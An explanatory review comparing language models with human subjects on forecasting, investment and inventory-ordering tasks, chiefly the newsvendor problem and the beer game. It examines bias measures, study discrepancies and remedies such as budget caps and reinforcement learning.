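$$x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Suppose the series averages zero, the latest value is 50 and $\rho$ is 0.2. The best forecast of the next value is 10. A forecaster who behaves as if $\rho$ were 0.6 would forecast 30, expecting too much of the jump to last. The models saw a chart of 40 values and made forecasts over five rounds, with one new value added each time. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the correct $\rho$ when forecasting one step ahead. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated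 it, as people do, and by more when the true value was low.

The larger models made the same error when forecasting five steps ahead, by which point a jump in a series with a low $\rho$ should have faded almost entirely. Their one-step forecasts also got worse when the researchers told them what kind of equation produced the series, though this information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

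In the second task, models looked at price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the good days stand out visually on the chart. Bini and colleagues correctly report that larger models moved towards this pattern, but most didn't reach it. In the smaller GPT and Gemini models, visually prominent gains slightly reduced investment. The estimated effect was still just below zero in the larger GPT-4 (−0.002) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.008). Only Claude 3 Opus had a positive effect (0.017). GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had mostly stopped doing the opposite of what people do, which is a weak reason to call their choices human-like.

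### The limits of a few famous questions

The evidence for Claude's change from one human-like preference to four is weak because there were few questions, and repeated runs don't add more. If the five human-like results had been spread at random across the two models' twelve questions, Claude 3 Opus would have received at least four of them about one time in eight. The evidence for Gemini's rise from two correct answers to ten on the belief questions is much stronger, since the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 2,800.

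Better memory could also produce the split. The questions come from well-known publications, the oldest from 1961. Textbooks usually give the right answer to a belief question, as with Linda, but for a preference question they can only report what most people chose. A model that remembered this material better would answer belief questions more accurately and preference questions more like a person, even if it handled unfamiliar decisions no differently. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains the change in preferences, but they did not test this. Their forecasting task is the best evidence that beliefs really improved, because it used randomly generated series that the models could not have seen.

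The two projects also got different results for GPT-4. The version Chen and colleagues tested usually failed the Linda question and the card puzzle on which the warehouse question is based, while the version Bini and colleagues tested passed both in every run. On framing, Chen and colleagues' version was more consistent. It preferred the certain option whether the disease question described lives saved or deaths, while Bini and colleagues' version switched its choice between the gain and loss questions every time.

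They were probably different models. Bini and colleagues list a version of GPT-4 that can read 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once, which OpenAI introduced after June 2023. Their prompts also required a short explanation with each answer, which may have helped. Either way, a claim such as "GPT-4 commits the conjunction fallacy" is hard to interpret without the version and the exact question.

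### Tests of newer models

The split does not hold as a general rule in tests from late 2026. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 management scenarios to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each scenario had a plain version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number, and the model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. A score of +1 means the manipulation moved the answer across the whole scale in the direction of the human bias, and −1 means it moved the answer equally far the other way.

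Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with a score of +0.16, or about one and a half steps on the longer scale. Framing scored −0.34, so the models responded to how a choice was described, but in the opposite way to people. Anchoring distorts estimates and framing distorts preferences, so this is nearly the reverse of the earlier pattern.

Loss aversion had the most extreme score, −0.59, but it is the hardest to interpret. Results varied widely across the five scenarios, and the average was not reliably different from zero. Kraishan also points out that a risk-neutral chooser would produce a negative score on these questions. If that explains the score, the plain and manipulated versions should get different answers, and the score doesn't measure bias. This explanation would be consistent with Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's models shifted to risk neutrality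 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, although Claude Opus 5 remained more cautious.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the claim that beliefs become rational. It tested Jev, a model that doesn't write text but returns a choice with probabilities for other software to use. Jev answered a two-option form of the Linda question correctly all 500 times, but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. A test that included only the original form would have given it a perfect score. Across 30 questions of this kind, Jev made the same error in 54 per cent of responses. New wording did not always cause failure, since Jev answered three adapted trick questions correctly every time.

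Jev also showed a framing effect, mainly in its probabilities rather than its choices. It picked the certain option in nearly every answer to the disease question, whether the wording described gains or losses. But the probability it assigned to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher in the loss version. A firm whose software uses only the final choice would hardly notice this, but it would affect a firm that uses the probabilities to decide which cases a person should check. Imperatrice and colleagues found a similar but smaller change for sunk costs. Jev rejected the investment all 2,000 times, but past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent in the original version.

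Jev is a specialized product, so its errors may not carry over to general models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) covers general models with a search tool and reports large differences between companies. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, measured 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but was not detectable in Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has a large confirmation bias although its choices are nearly risk-neutral, while Claude Opus 5 is more risk-averse but has no detectable confirmation bias.

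## How much to order for one selling season

Most questions in these broad tests don't show what an error would cost a firm. Questions about ordering stock for a single season do, because the best order and the cost of ordering too much or too little both follow from the prices. In the newsvendor problem, a buyer chooses one order quantity before knowing demand. Unsold stock is worthless afterwards, and the buyer loses a sale each time a customer finds the shelf empty. Fashion retailers often face a version of this problem because they must order before the season starts and cannot reorder during it.

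### The ordering rule

Suppose each unit sells for $p$ and costs $c$, and the buyer is considering one unit more than $q$. The extra unit costs $c$ whatever happens, and it brings in $p$ only if demand $D$ turns out to be greater than $q$. On average it more than pays for itself as long as

$$p\cdot P(D>q)>c$$

Each further unit is less likely to sell than the one before, so the buyer should stop where the two sides are equal. Replacing $P(D>q)$ with $1-P(D\le q)$ and rearranging gives the rule for the best order $q^*$:

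$$P(D\le q^*)=\frac{p-c}{p}$$

The chance that the order covers all demand should equal the margin as a share of the price. (If leftovers have a resale value $s$, the denominator becomes $p-s$.)

The standard experiment uses a price of 12 francs and demand that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. When a unit costs 3 francs, the fraction is 9/12, so the best order is 225 units, enough to cover demand 75 per cent of the time. When a unit costs 9 francs, the fraction is 3/12 and the best order is 75. Average demand is 150.5 in both cases, so ordering the average is too little when the unit cost is 3 francs and too much when it is 9.

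Missing the best order quantity by $d$ units lowers expected profit by about $d^2/50$ francs for either good. The best order earns about 1,017 francs on average for the high-margin good but only 114 for the low-margin one, so missing by 50 units costs 5 per cent of the maximum expected profit on the high-margin good and 44 per cent on the low-margin one. Any order above 151 units of the low-margin good loses money on average.

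### How people order

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, gave this task to business students at Duke University and analysed the orders of 33 of them. Each student made 15 decisions at each cost. Before ordering, students could look up the range of profits for any quantity, and afterwards they learned the actual demand and their profit. On average, they ordered 176.68 units of the high-margin good and 134.06 of the low-margin one. These orders show the pull to the centre, in which people order too near average demand, and so order too little of high-margin goods and too much of low-margin ones. Schweitzer and Cachon calculated that these average orders would earn 5 per cent less than the best order for the high-margin good and 61 per cent less for the low-margin one. Average orders hardly changed over the rounds, so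 feedback didn't help.

The pattern rules out several simple explanations. A risk-averse buyer would order too little of both goods, and a buyer who hated running out would order too much of both. Prospect theory could produce the pattern, but only if both gains and losses are possible. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which some students faced demand between 901 and 1,200. Even a buyer who ordered 1,200 units at a cost of 9 and sold only 901 would make 12 francs. With no possible losses, prospect theory predicts orders that are too low for both goods. The students had studied the newsvendor problem the year before, yet they still ordered too little of one good and too much of the other, averaging 1,093 and 1,022 units when the best orders were 1,125 and 975. The remaining explanations are that the students started from average demand and adjusted too little, or that they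 disliked a large gap between their order and actual demand.

The human result is solid. Teams at Cornell and the University of Texas at Dallas later repeated the experiment, aiming for 40 students at each site, and UT Dallas's results page lists it as fully reproduced. But more recent experiments by Deck and colleagues found that experience shrinks the bias, according to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. Comparing models with these students therefore doesn't show how models compare with experienced buyers.

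### Three older models over fifteen rounds

In *Large Language Newsvendor* (December 2025), Liu, Chen and Zhong ran the experiment on GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B, all of which were already old by then. They gave each model the price, the cost and the distribution of demand, and told it to maximize profit and explain its decision. After each of 15 rounds, they showed it the actual demand and its profit. They repeated each condition ten times with different demand sequences.

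A simple way to compare buyers is to ask what share $a$ of the necessary adjustment they make, starting from average demand $\mu$:

$$q=\mu+a\,(q^*-\mu)$$

A score of 1 means the best order, 0 means ordering average demand, and a negative score means moving from average demand away from the best order. The table gives this score for the average orders when demand is evenly spread. The last column shows the expected profit, in francs, of placing that average order every time.

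| Buyer | Order at cost 3 | Order at cost 9 | $a$ at cost 3 | $a$ at cost 9 | Profit at cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 1 | 1 | 114 |
| Students (2000) | 177 | 134 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 0.43 | −0.33 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 0.34 | −0.24 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −24 |

GPT-4 did slightly better than the students on the high-margin good and much worse on the low-margin one. The paper's finding that GPT-4 deviated up to 70 per cent more than people comes entirely from the low-margin good, where GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many and the students ordered 59 too many. The students' average order would have earned a small profit, while all three models' average orders would have lost money.

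"Pull to the centre" also describes GPT-4's orders poorly. It ordered more than average demand for the low-margin good, which anchoring on the average cannot explain. When the cost tripled, GPT-4 cut its order by only 7 units, while the students cut theirs by 43 and the best order fell by 150. GPT-4 seems to have picked a quantity somewhat above average demand and kept to it. The models' explanations fit this reading. They stressed the danger of leftovers for the high-margin good and the danger of missed sales for the low-margin good, which is the wrong way round. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units of the low-margin good and explained that it was balancing profit against risk.

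The same habit appears with the other demand distributions. With bell-shaped demand, the best orders are 184 for the high-margin good and 117 for the low-margin good. GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176. The high-margin order is close to the best one, but GPT-4 had ordered nearly the same amount when the best order was 225. With skewed demand, where a few seasons have very large demand, it ordered 168 and 164 when the best orders were 165 and 135. GPT-4o did much better here, with orders of 166 and 139. But the prompt didn't say how spread out the skewed demand was, so GPT-4o could not have calculated the best orders exactly and may have been partly lucky.

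Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran the same task independently and got almost the same orders from GPT-4 (183.80 and 171.29). Nine of their 11 models reproduced both human errors, ordering significantly too little of one good and too much of the other. But a buyer that ignored the cost and ordered 150 units every time would make the same errors, so this result doesn't show that a model decides as people do.

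Liu and colleagues' own adjustment score is unreliable. Their printed formula is inverted, dividing the necessary adjustment by the actual one, although the results in their table follow the usual version. The table also gives people a score of −0.27 on the low-margin good when it came first, which would mean they made the same mistake as GPT-4. That number matches a different measure in Schweitzer and Cachon's paper, one that tracks changes away from the previous round's demand.

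### What supplying the formula changed

According to the abstract of *Large Language Newsvendor*, GPT-4 was the least rational model because it overthought the problem, while GPT-4o was close to optimal. The table above doesn't support this. Without the formula, GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4 on the high-margin good and slightly better on the low-margin one, though both ordered far too much of it.

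GPT-4o was close to optimal in a different experiment, in which demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 and the prompt included the ordering rule. It ordered 1,126 and 976 units when the best orders were 1,125 and 975. GPT-4 also did well, ordering 1,112 and 980, which is 82 and 94 per cent of the necessary adjustment from average demand. Schweitzer and Cachon's trained students managed 56 and 38 per cent in the same demand range, though they had to remember the rule from their course. Only LLaMA-8B failed, ordering about 1,001 units whatever the cost.

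Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases persist even when the model has the formula, and they blame the models' architecture. But most of GPT-4's bias was gone. The experiment can't show exactly why, because it added the formula and removed any chance of a loss at the same time. The researchers also call this setting risk-neutral, but profits still vary. An order of 975 units at a cost of 9 earns between 2,037 and 2,925 francs, so a risk-averse buyer would still have a reason to order less.

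A third experiment added the formula and changed nothing else. Its results don't settle the question, because the paper reports only how the models' errors changed over the rounds, not their average orders. GPT-4o's trend was close to zero, which the paper takes as a sign that it adopted the best order immediately. But a flat trend could equally mean a constant error. Without the formula, GPT-4o's trend was just as flat for the low-margin good with bell-shaped demand, where it ordered 41 units too many.

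The example of overthinking is also doubtful. GPT-4 wrote that the formula suggested 225 units but that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. The paper places this answer in the low-margin condition, where the formula gives 75. If that placement is right, GPT-4's main error was applying the formula to the wrong cost or getting the fraction backwards, and reducing the order to 210 brought it slightly closer to the right answer.

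### A second benchmark and a prompt to reflect

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in August 2025, with 20 rounds of the newsvendor problem. They reported an anchoring factor equal to $1-a$, so 0 is the best order and 1 is average demand. On this scale Schweitzer and Cachon's students score about 0.65 for the high-margin good. The benchmark's results, also for a high-margin good, varied widely:

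| Model | Anchoring factor |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | none found |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.925 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 |

DeepSeek-V3's factor is above 1 because the model ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more. GPT-4.1 showed some of the bias, but less than the students did. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was the smallest and cheapest type of model that Google offered, so a model didn't need to be large to avoid this bias. But it did not do well on every ordering task, and had the worst results in the benchmark's supply-chain game. GPT-4o's factor would be about 0.66 in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the bias depends on the version and the prompt even under one model name. These figures cover only the high-margin good, not the low-margin orders on which Liu and colleagues' models did worst.

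The benchmark also tested for a framing effect. One prompt asked the model to maximize expected profit. The other asked it to minimize the expected shortfall from the profit it could have made by knowing demand in advance. The two goals are equivalent because the profit with perfect knowledge doesn't depend on the order. If models became risk-seeking when a prompt mentioned losses, as people often do, the second prompt should have raised their orders. The researchers had hoped to use this effect to correct orders that were too low, but they didn't find it. Qwen-2.5-72B's anchoring factor, for instance, was 0.70 with the first prompt and 0.74 with the second. A model's answer to the famous disease question is therefore a poor guide to how it will order stock.

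A prompt that Zhao and colleagues wrote to imitate slow, deliberate human thinking did help. Qwen-2.5-72B's anchoring factor fell from 0.70 to 0.255 under the profit wording and from 0.74 to 0.245 under the other. In the standard case, the drop under the profit wording would raise the order from 173 units to 206 and cut the lost profit from about 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. At least for Qwen, more deliberation brought the order closer to the optimum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 went wrong by thinking too much.

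### Whether models chase demand

The two projects disagree most sharply about demand chasing, which means moving the next order towards the last demand when past demand doesn't help predict future demand. Rudi and Drake describe a possible real case in *Observation bias effects on level and adjustment behavior*. US suppliers of flu vaccine made 95 million doses one year, and 12 million went unused. The next year they made 83 million, the number used the year before, and there were shortages. Real suppliers can't be sure that demand hasn't shifted, so following it may be sensible. In the newsvendor experiment, the buyer knows the demand distribution, and the last round's demand gives no information about the next.

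Chasing the last round's demand can also pull orders towards average demand. If a buyer starts each round from the best order and moves a fifth of the way towards the last demand, the average order will be a fifth of the way from the best order to average demand. Bostian, Holt and Smith's *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* (2008) presents a model of learning from recent rounds that reproduces the human pattern.

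Liu and colleagues report that models chase demand far more than people do. In the rounds that followed the largest gaps between order and demand, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand 83 to 100 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. But Zhao and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o, report that their models chased demand less than people did.

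Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured chasing. Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change, but Schweitzer and Cachon's students repeated their previous order 64 per cent of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had to make and justify a new decision each round, rarely did. Without the repeated orders, the students and GPT-4 look more alike. Among students who started with the high-margin good, 91 per cent of the changes after a large gap were towards the last demand, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. A difference remains when the low-margin good came first, at 58 per cent for students and 92 per cent for GPT-4.

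Counting how often orders move towards demand can also suggest chasing where there is none. A buyer who ignored the past and ordered a random number from 1 to 300 each round would appear to chase demand after 83 per cent of the largest gaps between order and demand, but after only about half of the smallest. A large gap usually means that the last order was extreme, say 20 units when demand was 250, so the next random order will probably be higher and count as a move towards demand. LLaMA-8B's figures, around 40 per cent after small gaps and 70 to 75 per cent after large ones, are no higher than random ordering would produce, although Liu and colleagues read this kind of rise as a reaction to large errors. GPT-4's figures are higher than random ordering would produce, so some of its chasing is probably real.

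Lau and Bearden (2013), in *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, found this problem in studies of people. Their simulations showed that the usual measures often detect chasing in orders that don't depend on past demand. They recommended the correlation between each order and the previous demand, the measure Zhao and colleagues used. However, Kirshner and Moritz (2020), in *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"*, traced the false alarms to orders that resemble the buyer's own previous orders, and defended a regression that estimates how far each order moves towards the last demand. For a firm, the regression has the advantage of measuring the size of the reaction. A model that adds two units after every shortage can appear to chase demand strongly when judged by direction or correlation, even though the habit costs the firm almost nothing.

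The models may also have behaved differently in the two studies. GPT-4o ordered close to average demand in *AIM-Bench*, which left little room for chasing demand. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) also found that models' newsvendor orders were steady from round to round, while people's varied a great deal. Instructions to seek or avoid risk moved the models' orders up or down as expected, but the orders still varied less than people's. The evidence that language models in general chase demand more than people do is weak, though it is somewhat better for GPT-4 under Liu and colleagues' prompt.

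### Reasoning models

No one appears to have published a repeated newsvendor test of the leading reasoning models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left reasoning models out, and the newest model in the two bias studies, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, dates from mid-2025. The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the 2026 models can recall the rule and apply it.

*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) had models search for the best order of a liquid using a simulation they could run 1,000 times. GPT-4o failed to produce a reasonable solution. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, recalled the ordering rule and used it to guide their search. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could write near-optimal ordering programs for harder inventory problems, according to *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026). It usually began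 by recalling a known result, then built small tests and added checks for special cases, such as when to order nothing. A model that works this way would be unlikely to order 175 units when the best order is 75, at least when its task is to write the ordering program.

Choosing the quantities directly, week after week, is a different task and is still difficult for current models. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (November 2026), 16 leading models bought stock for a simulated business over a quarter. A fixed buying rule earned 6,412 dollars. Only three models beat it on average: Claude Fable 5.2 earned 7,275 dollars, Gemini 4 Carbon 7,703 and GPT-6 Astra 7,749. The worst, GPT-6 Luna, lost 8,667 dollars. In 136 cases a model wrote down its own demand forecast, and in 107 of those it then stocked less than 60 per cent of it.

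Stocking less than the forecast can be the right choice. In the standard case, the best order for the low-margin good is half of average demand. But the business in this simulation could also lose customers by running short, and most models did worse than a rule that made no forecasts. Models often correctly noted what was going wrong but didn't change what they bought, whereas GPT-4's problem was buying too much of a low-margin good. Grok 4.7 noted the relevant connection in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days, while orders from the affected customers fell by more than 80 per cent.

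## Orders along a supply chain

In the newsvendor problem, a bad order hurts only the buyer, and only for one season. Most firms keep unsold stock from week to week and buy from suppliers who place orders of their own, so one firm's bad order becomes its supplier's demand.

### The beer game

Business schools have used the beer game to teach this since the 1960s. A retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Croson and Donohue (2006) ran the game with students in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*. In their version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take another two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a firm owes its customer costs a dollar. The players try to minimize the total cost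 of all four firms.

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more at each step up the chain. The bullwhip ratio measures it for firm $k$:

$$B_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{orders placed by firm }k)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{customer demand})}$$

Suppose customers buy 8 cases in the first week and 4 in every later week. The retailer and the wholesaler each want 12 cases in stock. Every week, each orders 4 cases, plus any shortfall from 12 or minus any excess. Both ignore the supply line, the stock they have ordered but not yet received.

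After the first week the retailer has 8 cases left, so it orders 8. The extra 4 cases take four weeks to arrive. Until then its stock stays at 8, and it orders the same missing 4 cases again in weeks 2, 3 and 4. It has now ordered 16 extra cases to fill a gap of 4, and it later orders nothing for six weeks to use up the surplus. The wholesaler receives four large orders in a row, runs out of beer and makes the same mistake with bigger numbers:

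| | Cases ordered, weeks 1 to 12 | Bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Retailer | 8, 8, 8, 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 10.5 |
| Wholesaler | 4, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 16, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 39.5 |

A retailer that counted its supply line would order 8 cases once and 4 from then on, for a ratio of 1.

People make this mistake too. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compared it to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. Most of his players blamed outside events for swings their own orders caused. Croson and Donohue told their students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so there was no trend to guess, but orders still swung more at each step up the chain. Other students who could see every firm's stock still gave the supply line too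 little weight, although orders at the upstream firms swung less.

A ratio above 1 isn't always a mistake. A firm that doesn't know whether demand has shifted has to update its forecast, and updating makes its orders vary more than demand. In a similar four-firm game in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a textbook ordering rule that updates its forecast had a ratio of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the far end of the chain.

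### Older models and student teams

Zhao and colleagues tested the five models from their newsvendor test in the beer game in August 2025, and all five amplified demand swings. Amplification was measured as a ratio of standard deviations between neighbouring firms. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which had shown no anchoring on average demand, had the highest ratios, 19.22 and 28.61 in two settings, and its costs were twice those of DeepSeek-V3. Giving the agents information about their partners cut Qwen-2.5's ratio from 13.78 to 4.45 in one setting and from 23.07 to 10.73 in the other. These ratios must be squared to compare them with ratios of variances, which makes Qwen-2.5's first improvement a drop from about 190 to about 20.

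With the same information, GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, the best in the test, because it started copying its partners' orders. Costs are a better guide than the ratio, because a ratio near zero means that a firm orders nearly the same amount whatever customers do, which can leave it with too much or too little beer.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared the costs of model teams with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. One copy of a model ran each firm for 20 weeks:

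| Team | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Students | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 |
| Small Qwen model, with customer demand shared and a budget cap | 652 |

The older models cost two to four times as much as the students, and the best set-up cost 80 per cent less. (The small model is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and Qwen2.5 3B in its table of results.)

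The student average is an unreliable benchmark, though. It comes from 11 games with costs between 695.5 and 8,784.5, after the researchers dropped one game that cost 208,920. The median game cost 1,735. Compared with the median, the best set-up saves 62 per cent instead of 80, and GPT-5 mini does worse than the students. So the small Qwen model beat a typical student team by a wide margin, but GPT-5 mini beat the student average only because a few student games went very badly. The best student team's cost was within 44 of the best model team's.

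### Whether models forget the supply line

Low costs don't show whether a model avoids the human error. Jiang, Hong and colleagues tested for it directly in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (April 2026), using two conversational models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each team played 32 games of 20 rounds, with demand between 0 and 8 as in Croson and Donohue's experiment. The researchers report that order variance rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain. They also estimated how strongly each agent's orders responded to stock on hand and to stock on the way (the supply line). Every team gave the supply line too little weight, including those made up entirely of reasoning models.

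Reasoning models made the same error as people, but their orders varied less. Customer demand in this game has a variance of 6.7. The median variance of orders was 12 for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 for GPT-5, both reasoning models, compared with 20 and 31 in two recent groups of human players. It was 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for GPT-4.1.

Adding one reasoning model to a team of conversational ones didn't reliably help. When the reasoning model ran any firm except the retailer, that firm's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behaviour, but it may only reflect the prompt, which didn't specify whose cost each agent should minimize.

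Letting all agents see each other's stock cut GPT-5's total cost from 567 to 412 and DeepSeek-V3's from 751 to 585. But the prompt for these games also told the agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so some of the gain may come from the clearer goal. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock levels helped little and often made the swings worse, but showing every agent the customer demand reduced costs for all the models they tried.

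The newest evidence comes from *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (November 2026), in which Joo, Cheon and Lee tested four recent models, all set to a low level of reasoning. In their supply chain, an importer replaces the distributor and receives its goods through a port. On day 11 the agents read that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30 per cent, and on day 16 the port authority announces whether the port will close. Each model played through the possible outcomes on ten sequences of customer demand, with and without the warnings.

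A closure would cost the importer about 12 units of supply, so a simple benchmark rule has the importer add 6 units to its target stock at a 50 per cent risk and 8.4 at 70 per cent. The extra orders below are those of the whole chain by day 15, when the update raised the risk:

| Chain | Extra units ordered | Cost with no warning and no closure | Average cost added by the warning | Supply line counted |
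|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rule | 14.0 | 593 | −2 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 618 | 17 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 686 | 26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 852 | 62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 1,051 | 169 | at most 27% |

The last column compares how much orders changed with each extra case on the way and with each extra case in stock. Opus 5.5's importer ordered 0.21 fewer cases for each extra case on the way and 0.25 fewer for each extra case in stock, so it counted 84 per cent of its supply line. Sterman's human players counted 34 per cent. Three of the four models did clearly better than that. Sonnet 5.5 did worse, and its retailer and factory even ordered more when more stock was on the way.

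The warning seems to have raised costs for every model, although ten demand sequences are too few to rule out chance for Terra and Sol. Over-reaction explains most of the loss for Opus 5.5 but not for Sonnet 5.5. Benchmark chains that ordered as much extra as Sonnet 5.5 lost only 23 to 37. Sonnet 5.5 lost more because it kept ordering while the port was closed. When the closure came after a raised warning, Sonnet 5.5's wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled.

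In normal weather, all four models had bullwhip ratios below 1 at every firm, so their orders varied less than customer demand. The 2026 models do not generally show the swings that Zhao and colleagues found in 2025. Sonnet 5.5's costs in normal weather were still 77 per cent above the benchmark, mainly because it held too much stock.

### Different orders in the same situation

Long and colleagues also found an error unrelated to forgetting. When they ran the same 25-week game 30 times with the same model, prompt and customer demand, the results differed from run to run. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The standard deviation of the cost was 45 per cent of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen-3 4B.

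They call this agent bullwhip. The ordinary ratio measures how much one firm's orders vary from week to week within a game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for a given week varies between identical games, and this variation grew both up the chain and over time. For a firm's order $q$ and customer demand $D$, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q)=\operatorname{Var}\big(E[q\mid D]\big)+E\big[\operatorname{Var}(q\mid D)\big]$$

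The first term comes from changes in demand. The second comes from the model and remains even when demand is the same in every run. To isolate it, the researchers held demand at 4 cases every week, and the orders still varied.

Amar found the same thing in November 2026 with a small current model, GPT-6 Luna. The factory's bullwhip ratio was 6.9 in one run and 113.4 in another with identical customer demand. Amar had first blamed failed calls to the model, which the software had recorded as orders of zero, but neither run had any failed calls.

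Student teams' costs varied even more than the models' did, by about 90 per cent of the teams' average cost in the 20-week games, but the teams were made up of different people. A firm can test a manager and then hire that same person, but a model it has tested once may place quite different orders the next time.

To make the runs more consistent, Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 and then 100 answers for every order and used the most common one. The runs still diverged as widely as before. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, so extra answers repeat the same poor reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation. A model that made the same poor decision every time would produce identical runs, so some randomness must remain even in the most common answer.

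It can do so when the model is torn between two orders. Suppose it answers 8 cases 55 per cent of the time and 20 cases 45 per cent of the time. A vote of 100 answers still picks 20 about one time in seven, and a 25-week game has 100 such votes. The chain then enlarges whatever differences remain. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, the variance that one agent's random differences cause grows at each further firm by a factor of at least

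$$\Gamma=1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

Here $\theta$ is the number of weeks of demand a firm wants to cover, and $\lambda$ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With $\theta=5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the factor is about 4.1, so randomness at the retailer grows at least 17-fold two firms up the chain.

### Budget caps and training

A budget cap limits excessive orders without changing how the model decides. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped agents from placing huge orders after running out of stock. In the 25-week game, this cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22 per cent and reduced the variation in cost between runs from 26 to 12 per cent. A real firm would find the cap harder to set because it doesn't know total demand in advance. If the cap is too low, the agent can't respond when demand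 rises.

Reinforcement learning changes the decisions themselves. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand. After each batch, they adjusted the model to favour orders that had led to lower costs than other orders in the same week and position. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and variation fell from 26 to 13 per cent. Training made the model about as consistent as the cap did, but saved nearly twice as much money. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

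Training a separate model for each firm failed, leading to higher costs than the untrained model. Long and colleagues attribute this to using each firm's own costs instead of the whole chain's, but their successful version also scored each order by the costs of the firm that placed it. The clearer difference is that the successful version used one shared model that learned from all four positions. This approach suits a company that owns its whole chain better than independent firms, which would have to pool their data.

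### Which error costs a firm more

Ignoring the supply line probably matters more, because it also makes random differences in orders more harmful. Suppose the retailer from the first example has 12 cases in stock and steady sales of 4 a week, and the model orders 8 one week for no reason. If it counts its supply line, it orders nothing the next week, which corrects the error. If it doesn't, it keeps ordering as usual until the 4 extra cases arrive. It then orders nothing for four weeks, cutting 16 cases to remove a surplus of 4, and soon runs short, which starts a new round of swings.

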